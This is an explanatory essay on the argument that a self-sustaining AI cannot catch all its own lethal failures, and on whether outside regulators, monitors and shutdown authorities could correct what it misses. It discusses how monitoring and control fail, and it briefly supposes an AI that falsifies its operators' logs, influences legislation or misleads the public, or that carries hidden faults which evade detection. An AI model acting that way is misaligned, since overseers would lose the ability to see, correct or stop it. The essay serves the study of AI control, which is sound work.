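# External human oversight and the argument that a self-sustaining AI cannot control its own failures

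## The argument that a self-sustaining AI cannot control its own failures

External human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means that people or institutions outside an AI system, such as regulators, independent monitors and shutdown authorities, watch it and can change or stop it. Today's AI systems depend on people for electricity, repairs and new hardware, which gives overseers obvious ways to intervene. A small group of writers has asked what would happen if an AI maintained and reproduced its own parts and so no longer depended on anyone. Remmelt Ellen and his mentor Forrest Landry argue that such an AI could not detect and correct all the failures it causes, and that some of the uncorrected ones would in time kill every human. One reply is that people outside the system might correct the failures it misses, but Landry holds that outside control fails as well.

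### Self-sustaining AI, control and lethal failure

A self-sustaining AI is a connected set of artificial parts that keeps learning from the world, and that operates, maintains and replaces those parts without needing humans. Ellen (2025) calls this "fully autonomous AI" in *Deconfusing 'AI' and 'evolution'* and "self-sufficient learning machinery" elsewhere. The set includes the mines, refineries, cleanrooms, power stations and data centres that the hardware depends on, so even a very capable language model does not qualify, while an economy that had automated its whole production chain would. Nobody has built such a system, and Ellen does not expect anyone to do so in the next few years.

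Ellen borrows a definition of control from *Impossibility Results in AI* (2021), a survey co-written by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. System A controls system B if A can influence B to bring about A's desired states. A "system" here is any non-empty part of the universe, so A could be a circuit, a program or a government ministry.

*Limits to Control*, a forum page that sets out the research field of that name, uses a deliberately low threshold for safety. It defines an AI as safe if the ambient conditions that its operations cause stay within the range humans need to survive. A lethal failure is an effect that would push conditions outside that range, so an AI can fail lethally while working perfectly and intending no harm.

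### Five steps and one failure

Ellen breaks control into five steps that a controller has to repeat for as long as the system runs. Suppose, for example, that the AI's chip plants switch to a new solvent because machine seals last longer in it. Traces of vapour escape, settle over farmland and slowly kill the soil organisms that crops need. The chips are unaffected, and no part of the AI is broken.

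1. Sensing: instruments have to pick up the compound, at trace concentrations, in fields far away from any plant.
2. Modelling: from those readings the controller has to work out where the compound goes, what it turns into and which organisms it harms.
3. Simulating: the controller has to run that model forward, probably by years, to see the harvests fail before they do.
4. Comparing: it has to set the forecast against a reference value for human survival, which means that someone or something has already settled how much loss of soil life counts as an error.
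5. Correcting: through its actuators (the devices with which it acts on the world) it has to change the process, and also deal with the solvent already in the ground.

Then the loop starts again, because the replacement solvent has effects too. A miss at any one step lets the failure through, and Ellen argues that the losses multiply from step to step. For example, if each step caught 90 per cent of the harmful effects that reached it, independently of the others, the whole loop would catch 59 per cent. At 99 per cent per step, it would catch 95 per cent.

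Ellen grants that every method of control is incomplete, in aircraft and thermostats as much as in AI. Incompleteness alone therefore does not determine whether an AI can be controlled well enough. He asks whether the control that is possible exceeds the control that is necessary.

### Why internal control falls short

In internal control, the AI's own parts do the detecting and correcting. Ellen's first reason for doubting it is the number of parts required. He argues that tracking the physical effects of a single piece of code takes many other pieces, because they have to represent that piece, the circuits around it and the layers of hardware beneath it. But these trackers also run on hardware that gives off heat, wears out and needs replacing, in the example with chips from the same plants that use the solvent. More trackers are therefore needed to track the effects of the first ones.

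If each part of a system needs k parts to monitor it, then n parts need kn monitors, those monitors need k²n more, and the total n(1 + k + k² + …) grows without limit when k is 1 or greater. So it seems right that no system can keep a complete account of its own effects. But when k is below 1, the total converges to n/(1 − k), and k falls below 1 once a monitor may ignore most of what it could measure, as when one gas detector serves an entire factory floor. The argument therefore rules out monitoring every lethal effect only if the controller cannot tell beforehand which effects matter.

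Adding parts also adds ways for parts to affect each other. Ten parts form 45 pairs, and 1,013 groups of two or more. Twenty parts form 190 pairs and 1,048,555 groups. Ellen concludes that extra intelligence does not simply help, because a more capable AI has more components and so more interactions to track. An engineer would answer that most possible interactions never occur in a well-designed machine, since designers isolate components from one another and limit what each can do. Ellen accepts that this works, but says that constraints tight enough to make the code predictable would also make it too rigid to cope with a messy world, and that such an AI would arguably never become self-sustaining. This is an empirical claim about how rigid an AI can be and still sustain itself, and he gives no measurement to support it.

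Correction also comes late, because inspecting a new piece of code takes many processor cycles, during which its effects are already spreading. Ellen argues that the system cannot pause everything for the inspection, because that would also pause the inspector, and because nobody can learn the full effects of new code without running it alongside the code it will work with.

The delay would matter less if small effects stayed small. *What if Alignment is Not Enough?* (Petillo, 2024), a summary of the argument that was edited with Ellen's help, contrasts two kinds of physical system. In a gas, the chaotic movements of the molecules average out, so a simple law predicts the pressure. When three bodies orbit one another, tiny measurement errors grow exponentially and ruin the forecast. If an error doubles every day, measuring a thousand times more precisely extends the forecast by about ten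 days. Petillo asks whether the world that an AI acts on is more like the gas or the three bodies.

It presumably resembles both, in different places. Chaos limits long forecasts more than it limits frequent correction, because a controller that measures again every hour does not require a forecast of next month's state. Correction is difficult when a harmful effect grows substantially within one control cycle, or is beyond repair by the time any instrument detects it. The solvent could be an example of the second case. Ellen has shown that such cases can exist, as one would expect, but not how common they are.

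### Substrate-needs convergence

So far, the uncorrected effects could be of any kind, and most unintended effects of a machine do little to anyone. The argument relies on substrate-needs convergence to conclude that they would become lethal. This is the claim that selection, over time, favours the parts of a self-sustaining AI whose effects help sustain those parts, and that these effects make the environment unlivable for humans.

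Hardware wears out, so the AI has to keep making replacements. The replacements vary because manufacturing is imprecise and learning constantly produces new code. Some variants have effects that lead to more copies of them, so they become more common. In the example, machines in the plants with the new solvent last longer, so more of the next plants follow their design. This can happen without any planner wanting the farmland dead. Ellen's mechanism therefore differs from the better-known idea of instrumental convergence, in which an AI with almost any goal would *plan* to survive and gather resources because both are useful.

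Ellen argues that the result would be lethal because electronics tolerate a far wider range of temperatures and pressures than bodies do, and making them requires conditions no body survives, such as the temperature of about 1,400 °C at which silicon melts. The controller stops variants whose harm it detects, so the variants that spread are those whose harm it misses. Ellen adds that a control system for human benefit is a burden on the machinery that carries it. Evolution has maintained the human immune system because it helps people survive and reproduce. A system that restrains an AI for the sake of humans gives the AI no such advantage, so he expects selection to remove it.

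Part of this argument is hard to dispute. If copies vary and some variants persist better than others, there will be some selection. Ellen's readers questioned how strong it would be. One pointed out that computers already copy software almost perfectly. Another proposed keeping the controller identical across many redundant copies and letting it direct changeable tools that are not themselves self-sustaining. Ellen's essay partly answers this by saying that a controller must keep learning to predict an AI and a world that both keep changing. But learning new facts is different from acquiring new goals. The proposal depends on the controller doing the first without the second, and Ellen does not show that this is impossible.

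There is little evidence about how quickly extinction would happen. Landry estimates that it would take less than 500 years, and Ellen writes that it would take hundreds of years at most. Their reasons are qualitative. They argue that code copies in milliseconds and hardware in weeks, and that present conditions on Earth are far from what hardware needs. Ellen says he is not able to do the rate calculations. The one figure he offers comes from extrapolating the past thousand years of energy use, which implies that waste heat would make the Earth's surface hot enough to melt lead in under 400 years. That extrapolation covers growth in energy use by anyone and does not include selection. One critic expects the selection effect to be too weak to measure before the sun explodes, but has no calculation either.

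### The nine premises and the fifth

Petillo arranges the argument as a chain of nine claims, eight premises and a conclusion. He does not say whether he believes it; his aim is to show that it is plausible. In condensed form:

1. Every system, however intelligent, is limited in how fully it can sense, model, simulate, evaluate and act on the world.
2. Machinery that modifies itself has effects that it cannot foresee.
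3. Because of such effects, some subsystems will come to act in more growth-oriented ways than the AI intended.
4. Selection favours these subsystems over those that serve the AI's original goals.
5. **The control needed to preserve the original goals against selection is greater than the most control available to any system of any type.**
6. Over time, the subsystems that best meet their own needs replace the rest.
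7. Silicon-based machines and carbon-based life have incompatible physical needs.
8. Self-sustaining machines have a competitive advantage over biological life.
9. The AI therefore destroys biological life in the long run, as a side effect, whatever values it started with.

The fifth premise is the argument's main crux, as both defenders and critics have said. Someone can accept the first four, agreeing that control is imperfect and selection is real, and still think that a competent controller would keep the growth-oriented subsystems in check, in which case the conclusion does not follow. Petillo says that proving the premise is outside the scope of his essay. When a reader asked for a link to a proof, a defender replied that people must understand the argument's overall shape before its formal version can help them.

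The most direct objection came from another reader of the same essay, who agreed that some error is nearly inevitable but argued that small errors need not compound into a loss of control. People run complicated systems with very low failure rates by operating below the limits of what they can do and spending resources on backups, so that errors cancel out. The reader argued that an AI better at this than people should find control easier.

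Ellen concedes the point for the systems that engineers know. A computer corrects a flipped bit by comparing it with a stored copy, and redundancy works well in aircraft, whose code does not keep rewriting itself. But he replies that "error" gets harder to define as the scale grows. Whether the word "kill" in a program's output is a mistake depends on the sentence around it. A neural network can carry a hidden fault that appears only when one particular input triggers it, and finding that fault by inspection may be computationally infeasible. An entire machine economy has no stored copy of its correct state. On his account, low failure rates would carry over only if nothing selected for harmful errors or if control caught them all fast enough.

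To complete the monitoring inequality, Landry needs a reason to think that a controller cannot know beforehand which effects to watch. He argues that failures happen in the places where nobody thought to look. His example is a door that came off an airliner in flight, although Boeing and the US aviation regulator had procedures that should have prevented it and had tightened control after the loss of two 737 Max aircraft. A model of the world has to leave most of the world out. Deciding what can safely be left out is a different problem from getting the model right, and adding controllers to watch the controllers does not solve it.

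Boeing's case is a persuasive account of how accidents happen, but it falls short as support for premise 5 because it shows that control sometimes fails, not that failures accumulate until control is lost. Air travel as a whole is the standard counterexample. Petillo gives a better answer in *Lenses of Control* (2024), arguing that this objection concerns the wrong kind of error. Engineers have mostly succeeded in preventing crashes, but they have made far less effort to control how jet aircraft change society or how those changes affect the next generation of aircraft. A lethal failure would be of this wider kind, so a low crash rate is little evidence for or against it.

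### What anyone has proved

Several formal results are close to premise 5. *Impossibility Results in AI* reports a proof that perfect control fails in degenerate, self-referential cases, including when a system tries to control itself. The proof covers explicit control, roughly the literal execution of commands, and the survey leaves other forms to further research. Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, cites the physicist David Wolpert's conclusion that no device can control itself and that no two distinguishable devices can control each other. The conclusion about two devices does not cover one-way control, where the controlled device does not control its controller. Yampolskiy allows that a conclusive proof about AI may be lacking, and falls back on the weaker claim that making a powerful AI safe is difficult. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment,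 Static and Dynamic* (2026) presents a theorem that no universal procedure can certify the safe behaviour of a highly expressive AI infallibly, completely and tractably. The theorem does not cover a procedure that tolerates a small error rate, or one that certifies some designs and leaves the rest undecided.

All these results put an upper limit, short of perfection, on the control that is possible. Premise 5 compares possible control with necessary control, so it also needs a minimum for the control that is *necessary*, and that minimum must be higher than the upper limit. Nobody has published a measure that includes both quantities.

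Ellen led a project at AI Safety Camp, a research programme, to put the argument into mathematical notation. According to the project's call for participants, no theorem of this kind existed. Landry had formalised his reasoning, but in a mixture of computer programs and his own analytical language that other researchers could not readily check. Anders Sandberg, a researcher who had spent hours talking with Landry, suggested a toy model in which mathematical functions with binary values represent the AI and the system that is supposed to align it. The functions differ in the size of the circuit needed to compute them and in their "hashiness", meaning how thoroughly they mix information. A cryptographic hash is the extreme case, where the only way to find the output is to run the whole computation. One could then ask how the resources needed for control grow as the controlled function becomes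 larger and more hashy, which is at least the kind of question premise 5 raises.

The same circle met at the *Limits to Control Workshop* at the University of Louisville from 11 to 13 June 2025. Sandberg was due to give a talk on theoretical limits to control, subtitled "Do any of them actually tell us anything?" The workshop's page also announced two papers, one on control limits by Sandberg, Aybars Kocoglu and Thibaud Veron, and one on a logical framework by Richard Everheart. At the end of May 2026, the page still listed both as forthcoming, and no published version of the first has been found.

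The remaining sources are mostly forum essays. The LessWrong edition of *Limits to Control* (2025) lists ten posts from 2023 to 2025, half of them by Petillo. In academic philosophy, Boudry and Friederich's *The Selfish Machine*, published in *Philosophical Studies*, examines a related claim, Dan Hendrycks's argument that natural selection will give AI systems drives for self-preservation and dominance. Ellen thinks Hendrycks's argument is roughly right but incomplete. Premise 5 has not been proved. It may still be true, but anyone who relies on it is relying on an intuition about magnitudes.

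### No guarantee, or certain extinction

Ellen draws two conclusions, one much stronger than the other. The weaker one, which he calls uncontainability, is that nobody can soundly guarantee that the chance of extinction from a self-sustaining AI will stay below an acceptable level. He doesn't require that level to be zero, and he suggests considering a period of 500 years. The stronger one, convergence, is that the chance of extinction approaches certainty given enough time, and that nothing can change this trend.

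Uncontainability is about what people can know, so it could hold even for an AI that would in fact have done no harm. Convergence predicts what will happen, which requires the strongest form of the selection step. It is also uninformative without a rate. One of Ellen's readers remarked that the second law of thermodynamics makes human extinction inevitable too, and that the timescale is what matters. A danger of one in ten thousand per century tends to certainty if it recurs for ever, but over 500 years it amounts to about one in two thousand. If the danger shrinks quickly enough, the total never gets near certainty. For example, a danger of 1 per cent in the first century that halves in each later century adds up to less than 2 per cent for all time. Convergence therefore requires selection to keep the danger from dwindling, even though the controller is also learning.

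Ellen thinks uncontainability is reason enough, on precautionary grounds, not to build such an AI, and one can agree with him while rejecting convergence. An external overseer would have to guarantee containment to answer the uncontainability claim, but would only have to keep the danger low to answer the convergence claim.

### Any control, or only built-in control

Whether an external overseer could do either depends on which methods of control the argument covers, and its proponents' wording varies on this. Petillo's fifth premise covers "any system of any type". *Limits to Control* refers to "any method of causation". The introduction to *Substrate Needs Convergence*, a sequence of essays on the theory, calls it impossible in principle for a self-sufficient machine ecosystem to be compatible with biological life. On this reading, the argument applies to regulators and inspectors as well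 as software. Landry's Boeing example is consistent with this, since a government regulator was among the controls that failed.

Other passages are narrower. When Ellen answered the objection about small errors, he asked whether "any built-in control method" could catch them in time. In *Designing for perpetual control* (2025), he addresses how to set a machine's initial state so that it never enters an unsafe one, and considers "building in" control as the solution. The monitoring inequality is about internal parts that track internal parts. Even *Limits to Control*, which is worded broadly, describes engineered control as tracking effects internally and then correcting them externally.

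*Deconfusing 'AI' and 'evolution'* contains both versions of the argument. Ellen first argues that a controller must run on artificial hardware to keep pace with the AI, and so must either become a self-sustaining AI or merge with one. He then says that the limits on prediction apply whether or not the controller is part of the AI. But in both passages the controller is an algorithm. A human institution that can cut off the electricity is not obviously an algorithm, and the definition of control that Ellen borrowed does not exclude such an institution.

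Landry's reasons against internal control do not all apply equally well to external control. Interactions multiply and small effects grow no matter who is watching. The regress of monitors is different, because it arises when monitors add to the system they watch. Selection also wears down a controller made of parts on which selection acts. People outside the system are not such parts, at least at first, although "No People as Pets" argues that they would lose the economic leverage to intervene. Premise 5 leaves room for an external overseer if it covers only built-in control, but needs a further argument about people if it covers all control. Landry argues that an overseer who can intervene does not stay outside the system.

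## The case that humans outside the system can correct what it cannot

A defender of external oversight can accept most of what Landry and Ellen say about internal control and still reject their conclusion. If an AI's own parts cannot catch every lethal failure, people who are not among its parts might catch the ones that remain. They would not need to understand everything the AI does. They would only have to notice when it is making conditions unsurvivable, and act before the damage is permanent. The case consists of four claims about these people:

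1. They add monitoring capacity without adding to the parts that need monitoring.
2. The selection that acts on the AI's parts does not act on them.
3. They can replace or remove a part without understanding how it works.
4. They judge the outcome by whether humans survive, whatever the AI's internal measures show.

One claim can fail while the others hold, and they are not equally strong.

### Monitoring without a regress

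Ellen's regress of monitors arises only when the monitors are parts of the AI. A soil scientist who samples a field near a chip plant also causes side effects, such as a few holes in the ground, but nobody has to track those to find out whether the AI is killing the soil. If each of n parts needs k outside monitors, the total number of parts and monitors stops at n(1 + k), however large k is.

That would still be far too many monitors for a machine economy with billions of parts. Outside overseers can avoid this problem by measuring results instead of tracing causes. People need breathable air, safe water, food and tolerable temperatures, and most effects that could kill everyone would show up in one of those, whichever part caused them. A thermometer can show that a river is warming even if no one knows which of ten thousand machines is heating it. The amount of monitoring then depends on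 the size and variety of the human environment, so an AI could double its number of parts without doubling the overseers' work.

Measuring results reveals harm only after it has begun, and it can show that a field is dying without showing why. Someone also has to check the soil scientist, who may be careless or corrupt, but this is ordinary auditing, and the amount of work does not grow each time the AI adds a part.

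### Selection among the AI's parts

In *The convergent dynamic we missed*, Ellen compares internal controls that protect humans to a faulty immune system that kills healthy gut bacteria. Selection would remove such an immune system. External oversight is more like a working immune system, because the humans who pay for it also benefit from it. A machine economy that copies a successful chip plant does not copy the inspector who visits it. If oversight slows the machinery down, machines that evade it gain an advantage, but their advantage does not abolish the ministry that employs the inspector.

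Ellen counters that methods of error correction "select for the variants that can escape detection". He is discussing methods inside the AI, but the same logic applies to detectors outside it. Insects, for example, evolve resistance to pesticides that humans apply.

How much this matters depends on what the overseers measure. If a regulator bans one solvent, a plant can immediately escape the ban by switching to a close chemical relative, which may be just as toxic. Escape is harder if the regulator acts whenever soil organisms start dying. A variant would then have to leave the soil alive, which is what the regulator wanted, or else do its damage where nobody takes samples, corrupt the samples, or cause harm too quickly for anyone to respond.

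A second set of checks also lets fewer harmful variants through, provided that it does not miss all the same ones. Suppose the AI's own checks miss 10 per cent of harmful variants and the outside checks miss 20 per cent. If the misses are independent, 2 per cent get past both. But if the outside overseers rely on the AI's instruments and so miss everything it misses, their checks add nothing and 10 per cent still get through.

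Overseers face a different kind of selection. In *4 types of AGI selection, and how to constrain them*, Ellen includes competition between institutions among the processes that favour more general AI, since companies adopt whatever brings them profit, influence or resources. A regulator that holds back a profitable industry may lose its budget. The claim is therefore only that overseers escape the selection acting on the AI's parts, not that nothing will weaken them. Ellen's essay also offers some support for outside correction. It aims to describe how communities can constrain these processes by acting now, so he evidently thinks that outside action can work while humans are still building the AI.

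### Removing what nobody understands

An internal controller has to work out what a process does in order to correct it, whereas an outside authority can use the cruder method of stopping or reversing the process without fully understanding it. Regulators around the world grounded the Boeing 737 Max in March 2019, long before investigators had finished explaining why two of the aircraft had crashed. In the solvent example, a ministry could order the plants back to the old solvent as soon as the fields around them began to fail. If the fields recovered, the order would have worked, even if nobody ever learned which organisms the vapour had been killing.

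Ellen concedes that humans can select among aircraft designs, because humans produce the aircraft. The same is true of today's chips and data centres, which humans also produce. But this reason does not cover designs that machines produce by themselves, and whether humans would keep any leverage over those is a separate question.

Removal still takes some knowledge. If the AI introduced forty new processes in the year before the fields failed, the authority has to find out which one is responsible. It could suspend half of them, see whether the soil recovers, and keep halving. With a single culprit and clear results, this takes at most six rounds, or six years if each round lasts a growing season. It could instead suspend a different combination of processes in each of six regions at once, and identify the culprit from the pattern of recovery after one season. The authority can do this without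 a theory of how the solvent kills, but it needs time, the power to suspend twenty processes on suspicion, and an AI that keeps running safely without them.

### Judging by human survival

A controller inside the AI has to preserve its reference value for human survival through every later round of learning and rebuilding, and that value has to keep meaning the same thing. For example, a controller could hold "soil health" at its target for decades while the index it uses for soil health gradually stopped tracking whether crops grow.

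Farmers can see that their crops have failed without consulting an index. They can object without first agreeing how much soil life is acceptable, and they care about the answer because they depend on the food. This is probably the most convincing of the four claims when the people affected are the ones who decide. It weakens as institutions grow larger, because a ministry acts mostly on permitted concentrations, incident counts and economic statistics, any of which can also drift. The public can correct the ministry's measures if it sees the harm, but a trace compound that shortens lives slightly may go unnoticed for a generation.

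### A fault that every internal check shares

Suppose the AI in the solvent example has gas detectors at every plant fence, a detailed model of how the vapour spreads, and a thousand copies of its safety software that compare results. All of them use the same figure for the solvent's half-life in soil, one day, which comes from a laboratory test in bright light. In real soil, which is dark, the half-life is 200 days.

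Suppose one gram of the compound settles on each hectare every day, and soil organisms start to die at 100 grams per hectare. The amount in the soil levels off at the daily amount times the half-life in days, divided by 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2). With the AI's figure for the half-life, that is about 1.4 grams. With the true half-life, it is about 289 grams, and the soil passes 100 grams after four months. No alarm sounds, although all the detectors work and only one number in the model is wrong.

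More checking of the same kind would not find the fault. A reader of *The convergent dynamic we missed* proposed a large population of AI copies that repeatedly check each other's entire software and switch off any corrupted copy. This is a good defence against random changes, and the reader argued that selection would need exponentially long to get even one altered bit past it. But the wrong half-life has been in every copy since the start, so the checks would find no difference between them.

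An ecologist who counts earthworms in the fields does not need to know the half-life. If she finds half as many worms near the plants as the year before, and no change further away, the ministry has good grounds to order a return to the old solvent. If the order takes effect after a year, the soil will hold about 207 grams per hectare by then, and the level will take another seven months to fall below 100. The ecologist will have caught a failure that a thousand internal checks missed, but the organisms will still have spent about fifteen months above the dangerous level.

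The ecologist found the fault because she did not share the AI's assumption, and being human mattered only to the extent that it made this more likely. An official who took the half-life from the AI's own database would have missed the fault, as the AI did, and an AI that sent out machines to count worms might have found it. The example therefore supports independent measurement more directly than human oversight. A defender of the reply can add that humans outside the AI are well placed to provide that independence, because they did not learn from the same data and do not run the same software.

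### Monitors, regulators and shutdown authorities

"The overseer" in this reply is usually several people or institutions, and few of them can do everything the four claims require. The ecologist can see the harm but cannot stop it, and the ministry, which can, depends on her to tell it where to look.

| Overseer | What it sees | What it can do | How fast it acts | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
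| Monitor, such as a soil survey or an outside evaluator | Samples, measurements and logs from the places it can reach | Warn others and publish findings | Seconds for an automatic alarm, months or years for a survey | Access, sound instruments and data that the AI has not shaped |
| Regulator | Reports from monitors, companies and the public | Set limits, demand changes, impose fines, ban a process | Days or weeks for an emergency order, often years for a new standard | Legal authority, expert staff and someone able to carry out its orders |
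| Shutdown authority | Alarms, often with little information about their cause | Cut power, disconnect or seize equipment | Minutes to days once it decides | Physical reach, permission in advance and willingness to bear the losses |

A monthly survey, a six-week inquiry and a one-day shutdown could together take about two and a half months from the first measurable harm, even if everyone does their job. A single body doing all three tasks might be quicker, but it would have to judge whether its own measurements justified its orders. Stopping a system may be easier than correcting it while it runs, depending on what else would stop with it.

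### Control, oversight and where both fail

Regulations often use "oversight" and "control" interchangeably. In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) distinguish the two and use "supervision" to cover both. They use "control" for operational measures that aim to prevent failure, either by setting limits before a system runs or by intervening while it runs. Oversight works after the event, or at the level of policy and management, by detecting failures, repairing the damage or giving people a reason to avoid the next one. Examples of control include a sandbox that confines a program and a person who can lock a machine out, while accident inquiries and liability for harm are forms of oversight.

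The distinction between oversight and control matters because one often needs the other. Software that flags an anomaly is a form of preventive oversight, but it prevents nothing unless someone can then intervene, which is control. Manheim and Homewood draw on research by Cullen and Brennan, who studied how company boards control, monitor and oversee businesses and found that a board cannot do all three at once. In the solvent example, the ecologist only oversees, and control begins when the ministry orders the plants to change.

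The boundary between a system and its overseers is partly a choice. A factory might have an automated production line and a human inspector who rejects faulty products. Manheim and Homewood point out that a manager can describe this as two parts, with the inspector overseeing the line, or as one system with a human inside it. They argue that if something external controls a system's output, one should assess both together. The choice can also affect how the manager runs the factory. Landry's counter-reply starts from much the same observation about overseers.

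Overseers cannot correct a failure they have not found, and finding one often requires a good understanding of the system. This somewhat weakens the claim that they can manage without that understanding. Manheim and Homewood give the example of language models that write code for large software systems. A person can watch every change as it happens and still have no idea what it will do, because even the system's own developers often cannot tell. The claim holds where the harm is visible from outside, as dead worms are, but it is much weaker where only someone who understood the code could recognise that something was wrong.

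Some systems, such as a car's fuel injection, also run too fast for any person to supervise. Engineers build strict limits into fuel injection instead, which works because they know the engine and can specify every relevant condition in advance. Nobody can do that for a system that changes itself or moves into new settings. Damage may also be permanent, since an inquiry cannot reverse a death the way a bank can reverse a fraudulent payment it discovers a day later. Errors can take a long time to discover, and sometimes the system produces data that hide them. Software that sends police to a district leads them to record more crime there, and the records then seem to confirm the software's prediction.

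Supervision can also lapse without anyone deciding to end it. If a self-driving car is programmed to pull over and wait when a sensor fails, the safeguard depends on someone being there to notice. Once the operator starts using the car for deliveries with nobody inside, that condition is no longer met, although neither the car nor the safeguard has changed. Such changes of use would be routine in a self-sustaining AI.

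When no better measure is available, Manheim and Homewood suggest measuring supervision as the product of coverage, detection and remediation. If overseers watch 90 per cent of the relevant processes, detect 90 per cent of the failures in them and repair 90 per cent of what they detect, they deal with 73 per cent of all failures. Losses multiply here just as Ellen describes inside the AI, but an outside loop only has to deal with the failures that the inside loop lets through. If the inside loop dealt with 95 per cent of failures and the outside loop with 73 per cent of the rest, 1.4 per cent would remain. This calculation generously assumes that failures the AI misses are no harder for outsiders to spot.

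Manheim and Homewood are hopeful about supervising limited systems that people understand well. They doubt that oversight or control is a workable way to reduce risk in many of the more autonomous systems proposed, especially those with dangers nobody has thought of. A self-sustaining AI clearly belongs in that group. But they do not prove that supervision must fail in such systems, and they allow that someone could make a case for it with a particular system and a particular risk.

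### Control in successive layers

Nancy Leveson, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, gives outside control a more central place. Her approach, STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), treats safety as a property of the whole system, including the people and organisations around the machinery. The system is safe while it stays within limits called safety constraints, and an accident means that control has failed to keep it there, even if no component broke. The solvent plants, which damage the fields while working as designed, would be a standard case.

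Controllers in this approach form a hierarchy. Operators constrain the machine, managers constrain the operators, and regulators and courts constrain the managers. Each layer needs information from the one below. A 2026 essay that shares the title of Leveson's book, *Engineering a Safer World*, applies the hierarchy to AI and adds the public as an outer layer, which acts through democratic debate and political decisions. A controller at any level needs ways to sense, understand, decide and act. These are close to Ellen's five steps, but here either a ministry or a machine can carry them out.

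Landry takes the example of the Boeing door as a sign that failures get past any set of controls. An engineer following Leveson would ask which layer lacked the information or authority to enforce its constraint, and then repair it. Both would agree that the existing controls failed, but they disagree about whether repeated repair makes the next failure less likely, and a single accident cannot settle that.

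STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) is the analysis method based on STAMP. In the solvent example, analysts would begin with the loss they want to prevent, crop failure, and the hazard that leads to it, too much of the compound in the soil. Next, they would map who controls whom. Third, they would list the ways a control action can be unsafe. The ministry might fail to order a withdrawal, order the wrong one, order it too late, or lift it before the soil had recovered. Finally, they would look for causes. The ministry may have no soil samples, it may have the wrong figure for the compound's half-life, or its order may never reach the plants.

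Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, adapted this last step to AI. They compiled prompts that help analysts look for AI-related causes in each part of a control loop, including the controller, its model of the process, the actuators, the sensors and the delays between them. They demonstrated the prompts on an imagined intelligence agency that uses AI agents to monitor chats. They also note that an AI can be both the process that people control and a controller pursuing goals it learned in training. Many older methods of hazard analysis tend to overlook this because they assume that components have fixed behaviour.

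This gives the reply only limited support. Barrett and colleagues analyse a simple control loop in ordinary operation. They have not yet fully dealt with systems of many AI agents, AI that modifies its own architecture or training, or systems that have no single controller. A self-sustaining AI could have all these features. Barrett and colleagues call it an open question whether the framework applies to artificial general intelligence, and note that there can be no evidence yet. Overseers can use STPA to find where their control is weak, but not to show that enough control is available.

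One difficulty is that the outer layers are slow. *Engineering a Safer World* quotes Leveson's point that "standards can take years to develop or change" and so may lag behind the technology. Another is that AI can act on the layers that are supposed to control it. Aircraft manufacturers can lobby their regulators, but a capable AI might itself influence legislation, falsify the logs that its operator reads or mislead the public. Even if it attempted none of these, automating research would leave fewer employees who could notice and report a problem. The essay describes loss of control as a sequence in which each breach makes the next one easier.

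Similar technology could strengthen the layers too. The essay suggests AI tools for forecasting, for tracing which AI did what, and for helping a society reach decisions faster. These might shorten the regulator's delay considerably, but they would also make the regulator more dependent on AI, and so more likely to miss the same problems that AI misses.

### Oversight in law and in practice

The European Union's AI Act contains two different forms of external oversight. The first is in Article 14, which will require developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use, once the Act's rules for such systems apply. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard its output and interrupt it, for example with a stop button. This places a human close to a particular system, like the factory inspector.

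Manheim and Homewood object that the Act assumes that human oversight is effective and leaves standards bodies to define what that means. A company can comply on paper by employing someone to approve decisions that the software has in effect already made. That person may lack the time or information to know when to press the stop button they have been given.

The European Commission's powers over general-purpose models are closer to Leveson's outer layers. Since August 2026 it has been able to demand documents from developers, evaluate their models itself, require them to restrict a model or withdraw it from the market, and fine those who refuse. The code of practice for these models also covers loss of control. Barrett and colleagues report that the code defines this as humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.

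Outside audits and embedded evaluators could supply some of the information a regulator lacks. An auditor reviews a company's records and safety procedures, usually at intervals. An embedded evaluator works inside the company on behalf of another organisation and can see problems as they develop, but needs the company's cooperation every day. Manheim and Homewood think external review may be necessary because companies have reasons to hide their failures, or at least not to look hard for them.

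All these arrangements act on companies. When the Commission orders a model off the market, it relies on the developer's employees to carry out the order and on the developer's fear of fines. A self-sustaining AI would not need employees and might have no use for money.

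## The case that an overseer who can intervene becomes part of the system

An overseer could not rely on someone inside such an AI to obey orders, so it would need its own measurements and some physical means of controlling the machinery. The counter-reply to external oversight is that anyone in close enough contact with an AI to correct it is no longer outside it, and so runs into the same limits that defeat the AI's own controls.

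### From intervention to failure in five steps

1. To intervene in an AI, an overseer has to sense what it does, model it and act on it.
2. Sensing and acting join the overseer and the AI in a feedback loop, because each action changes what the overseer senses next.
3. The loop makes the overseer and the AI parts of one joint system.
4. The limits on control hold for every system, whatever its parts are.
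5. The joint system therefore cannot control all its own failures, including lethal ones.

Ellen states premises 1 and 2. He describes every method of control as a feedback loop that needs both detection and correction. Landry's essay "Control as a Causative Feedback Process" is on the reading list of the *Limits to Control Workshop*.

Landry supports premise 4 by arguing that adding more controllers does not settle what a model can safely leave out. The ministry's soil survey would be another layer of control, with omissions of its own. Landry grants that control usually works and that more intelligence usually improves it, but he denies that it will work every time. He also doesn't expect experience to solve the problem. Engineers normally meet fewer surprises as they learn more about a machine, but this machine is learning too and keeps producing new ones.

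He also writes that any attempt to control such an AI, "whether by internal or external techniques", must eventually fail, but he gives a different reason for each kind. He argues that internal control fails because the AI cannot simulate, detect and correct enough of its own effects. External control fails, in his view, because it relies on market incentives, which stop working once the machine economy no longer trades with people. In *Designing for perpetual control*, Ellen similarly divides the options into building a control mechanism into the machines and offering them something from outside that motivates them to keep people around. Neither option describes an inspector who has her own thermometer and a switch that cuts the power.

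Premise 3, which is a reconstruction, has to bring this inspector under the internal half of the argument instead of the external half. The nearest published remark is about an AI's own inspector, which Remmelt Ellen describes as "effectively topologically connected within the internals", meaning it runs on the same network of circuits. He adds that the AI would have to keep upgrading its inspector to understand new code, and that each upgrade would add more new code. A human inspector does not run on those circuits, but the point about upgrades applies to her more directly, since she too will need new instruments as the AI changes and may have to get them from the AI.

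Ellen argues that when researchers study the inside of neural networks, their successes lead them to misjudge how much capability they can safely allow, while the faults they missed keep growing in influence. If he is right, this year's inspection helps determine what the researchers will have to inspect next year, which makes them part of the system even though they share no hardware with the AI.

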